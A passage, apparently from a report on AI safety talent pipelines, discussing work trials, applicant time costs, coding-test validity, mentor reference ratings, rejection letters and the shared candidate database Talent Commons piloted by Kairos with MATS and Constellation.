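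The shorter length alone would allow only about three times as many, so the rest of the increase would have to come from larger groups or less supervision. Four weeks may be enough to see whether someone can write clearly and finish a task on time, but it is probably too short to assess a grantmaker, because Open Philanthropy usually needed about two months in its 2018 trials.

People who already have good jobs also find it much harder to spare a month. Employers could use short trials for junior candidates and offer experienced ones a part-time project or a fixed-term contract. Longer observation is already becoming more common. Some MATS fellows can stay for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS wants to add a residency of one to two years.

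Applicants already spend a lot of time on selection. MATS said its autumn 2026 application took one to two hours, but this seems to cover only the first stage. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), a rejected applicant for an earlier cohort recorded spending 22 hours, including 13 on applications to particular mentors and three on a work test.

Two of the 22 hours went on a coding test that may not be very useful. In three MATS cohorts, the test predicted who got in but not how well mentors thought they did afterwards, so the analysis recommends giving it less weight or dropping it. But applicants with weak coding scores probably got in only if they were strong in other ways, so the test could fail to predict performance among fellows and still help to screen the whole applicant pool.

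### Standard references and shared candidates

Employers also asked for a standard reference from each fellow's mentor, with separate ratings for research judgement, speed, communication and independence.

Rating each quality separately may not add much, however. When MATS mentors scored fellows on four qualities, the scores mostly rose and fell together, and a single factor explained 60% to 70% of the variation. Mentors may be letting a general impression affect every score. The form would probably be more useful if it asked for examples, such as what the fellow did when an experiment failed or how often the mentor had to step in.

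References could also make it harder for outsiders to get in. In the MATS data, references from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other type of reference, but they did little to predict mentors' later ratings once the analysis accounted for other information.

Programmes could do more for strong applicants they have no room for. The spring 2026 review found that many fellowships had left places unfilled, while others turned away people who might have been good enough. It suggested telling the strongest rejected applicants how close they had come and letting them go straight to an interview at a similar programme. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers two template letters that direct people to further training or other openings. A better rejection letter takes little effort, but it helps only if applicants have a realistic chance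 at the other openings.

Kairos is piloting a shared database called Talent Commons with MATS and Constellation. Organisations upload information about applicants and participants who consent, and employers with a vacancy can search the database. People can see everything in their own profile, add to it or leave at any time. For example, an organiser who came second for a job at MATS could hear from another employer without starting a new application.

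The main danger is that one mistaken judgement could hurt a candidate's chances with other employers. At present, someone whom one programme underrates can apply elsewhere and be judged afresh. Kairos could reduce this risk by sharing work samples and final-round results but not low scores. It also hopes to use the database to track what training programmes achieve, which would work much better if the database included rejected applicants.
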